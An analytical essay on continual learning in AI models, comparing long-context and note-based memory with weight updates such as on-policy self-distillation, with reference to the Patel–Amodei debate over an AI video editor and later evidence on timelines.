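A Bayesian learner begins with a set of hypotheses $h$ and a prior probability $P(h)$ for each. After seeing data $D$, it updates them by

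$$P(h\mid D)\propto P(D\mid h)\,P(h)$$

A long context helps with hypotheses that start out very unlikely. Suppose the right hypothesis has a prior $2^{1000}$ times lower than its best rival's, and each observation favours it by a factor of two on average. It then catches up after about 1,000 observations. But if its prior is zero, its posterior stays zero whatever the data, so a longer context doesn't help.

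Byrnes gives roughly this answer. Bayesian inference can do no better than the hypotheses it has to choose from, and he thinks the truth about a wholly new science lies far outside those available to a transformer in context. He takes no position on how well in-context learning otherwise approximates Bayesian inference. The disagreement is about whether the model gives the right ideas a very low probability or cannot represent them at all. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* leans towards Byrnes, suggesting that in-context learning probably recombines representations a model already has, whereas weight updates could form new ones. This guess is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it directly.

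Some models also fall short of ideal Bayesian learning on much easier material. A Bayesian learner's predictions don't get worse on average with more examples, as long as the true source of the examples is among its hypotheses. But the two small models that learned artificial languages from examples made more errors once the context got long. Either they couldn't represent those languages or they weren't updating properly. So even if in-context learning is roughly Bayesian over a few pages, it may not be over a few million tokens.

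### Moving the context into the weights

Another reply is to let the model learn in context first and then train it on the result. Byrnes leaves open whether this would work, but he says the learning would then come from the code that updates the weights, so even success wouldn't show that context can replace training.

Patel's June essay argues that learning requires compression into the weights, and that a cache which grows with every user's experience isn't scalable. He gives a fair account of the case for long contexts, which is that if employees become useful after six months, perhaps six months of work could fit in the window. But he calculates that Llama 3 70B's cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token, while training left only 0.075 bits in the weights for each token the model read, a 35-million-fold difference.

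The comparison shows how heavily training compresses its data, but it overstates how much memory long contexts need. A random token from a vocabulary of 128,000 contains only about 17 bits of information, so nearly all of the 320 kilobytes is there to make the token easy for attention to use. Newer models and cartridges show that designers can shrink the cache a great deal without putting anything into the weights.

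Patel's preferred method is on-policy self-distillation. Like the training of cartridges, it is a form of context distillation, but it changes the model's own weights $W$. The teacher is the model with a whole work session $c$ in its context, and the student is the same model without it. A common form minimises

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F_W(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\;\|\;F(\cdot\mid c,x_{<t})\big),\qquad x\sim F_W$$

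where $F_W$ is the student's prediction, $F$ is the teacher's, and $x$ is the student's own attempt at a task. Because the student writes the response, it gets corrections on its own mistakes. It also gets one for every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives a single reward for the whole attempt. And it doesn't have to memorise the session word for word, which would be a poor way to learn a job. One difficulty is that the corrections become less useful after a serious error, since everything that follows builds on it.

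The student can learn only what the teacher worked out from the session. If the model misreads Patel's taste in context, distillation makes the misreading permanent. So this kind of training also needs good in-context learning, but much less context. In Patel's forecast for the end of 2027, an AI might work alongside someone for a week, get a thumbs up or down, and distil what it learned from the good weeks. A week of text is about 500,000 tokens at Epoch AI's rate. Twenty-six rounds would cover six months with a window that holds one week.

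Learning may not accumulate over 26 rounds, because each round could overwrite something from earlier ones. Google Research wants its sleep framework to solve this problem. One person's work also provides little data. Patel's example of successful learning after release is Cursor's code-completion model, which learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective of predicting which edits users accept. He knows of no product that learns different things for different users in this way.

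He also describes a more speculative idea, "dreaming", in which the model builds simulations of its work and trains in them. EfficientZero, an earlier game-playing system, could probably beat a human novice after two hours with a new Atari game, because it played dozens of simulated games for each real step. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. For the video editor, the simulation would need a good model of Patel's taste, which is what the assistant is trying to learn.

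### The case for context and notes

The "prosaic" view of continual learning is that none of this may be needed. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that stay in its context, such as "this company prefers German", and longer documentation that it can open when needed. Nobody has to update weights for individual users. When the developer releases a better model, it gets the old model's notes, tidies them up and continues the work.

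Many months of work could fit in the context if the memory of each task is short. Suppose half of a million-token window is reserved for the current task and the other half for memories. An assistant that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens about each would fill the memory half in 50 days. If it wrote only 100 tokens about each, the space would last 500 days, by which time there would probably be several newer models. The detailed documentation can grow without taking up this space.

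Developers can train models to write more useful notes. They could have one copy of a model write notes after a task, give the notes to a fresh copy, and reward the first copy based on how well the second performs. Including some unrelated tasks would train the model to ignore its notes when they don't apply, and a small penalty for length would keep them short. It is difficult to identify the information a fresh copy would lack, which may explain why early memory features were so poor.

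On this view, notes replace only the part of training that would adapt a model to one job. Ordinary training still supplies the general ability, and any gain in intelligence has to come from the next release. Amodei takes a similar view in the interview. Byrnes's objection mostly doesn't apply to this version, since a video editor needs to learn one person's preferences, not a new science.

Patel objects to this idea in his June essay. He compares learning from notes to a saxophone class in which each student tries the instrument once, writes down what went wrong and passes the notes to the next beginner. Nobody would learn to play this way. The analogy fits skills that consist of many small adjustments nobody can put into words, but it fits less well when a model already knows how to edit video and needs to learn what a particular client wants. Editing probably involves both kinds of learning.

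Experiments give the prosaic view some support. According to Le Fil IA's *Des chercheurs de Nvidia jugent que les très grandes fenêtres de contexte* (2026), an AI-written news summary, NVIDIA researchers found that regular summaries and keyword search generally matched a full context at a fraction of the cost. Shao and colleagues report that models editing their own context improved 65% more with the same computation on a 24-hour programming task involving many agents. Both results concern keeping track of work over a day at most, so they provide little evidence about whether an assistant would develop better judgement over six months.

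In a 2025 reply to Patel, the newsletter Interconnects argued that models already pick up subtle context very quickly and don't have to replace people one for one. It quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who asked Patel how learning on the fly differs from being able to adapt to a new task. One difference is that a good employee does the hundredth task better than the first, while a model that adapts to each task from the same starting point doesn't improve. Asawa and colleagues measured this kind of improvement, and with full histories in context the gain was only about a quarter of what was possible.

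That result and the low scores on CL-bench are evidence about whether context could replace training, more than about whether long contexts work. Many of the contexts were short enough that length can't explain most of the failures, so a longer window wouldn't have closed the gap. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so neither test shows that the gap is permanent.

### What has changed since the interview

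The evidence on programming has moved toward Amodei's view. In February, Patel cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. In his November essay on AI research, he cites the evaluation organisation METR, which concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI.

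Patel has also shortened his timelines. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030 and considered 2027 plausible. He expects AI systems to automate AI research, where results are comparatively easy to check, and thinks the faster progress will produce systems as generally capable as people. He doesn't base the shorter timelines on longer contexts. On this view, AI systems may not learn on the job until automated researchers work out how, which could be soon.

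In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published on 24 November 2026, Patel still uses the video editor as an example, saying that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He still thinks current models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning ability. This is one client's judgement rather than a measurement, and he doesn't say whether he has tried giving the model a full record of his editors' work. But he chose this job as the test in February, and he is well placed to judge it.

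Patel's team does use AI for part of that job, though it still employs editors. According to a sponsor's message on the page for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a September episode of his podcast, Grok Bot reads the transcript of a rough cut, matches Patel's notes to the right moments, suggests edits using a file of his preferences, and picks candidate clips. The message is an advertisement, so it is weak evidence of quality. The method is ordinary, and it covers the clip selection that Patel rated seven out of ten.

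In the same episode, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, was asked what technical failure could prevent superintelligence by 2036. His default answer was that models might never generalise well enough beyond their training and that continual learning might also stay unsolved, though he thought this unlikely. Several new companies are trying to store knowledge in a model's weights. One of them, Engram, profiled in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put a team's knowledge into a model so that it knows the company like an employee of several years.

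The reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their reasoning as a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need constant updating. This is a good argument against a model that never learns after release, but a weaker one against long contexts, because new text in the context also updates what the model does.

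The periods Amodei forecast haven't ended yet. He gave continual learning one to two years, which means February 2027 to February 2028, and the video editor one to three years, which extends to February 2029. If an assistant does match Patel's editors by then, that may not settle the argument about context, since the assistant could be using a long history, a file of notes and weekly weight updates at the same time. Patel could find out which of them mattered by removing one at a time and seeing whether he then prefers a human editor.
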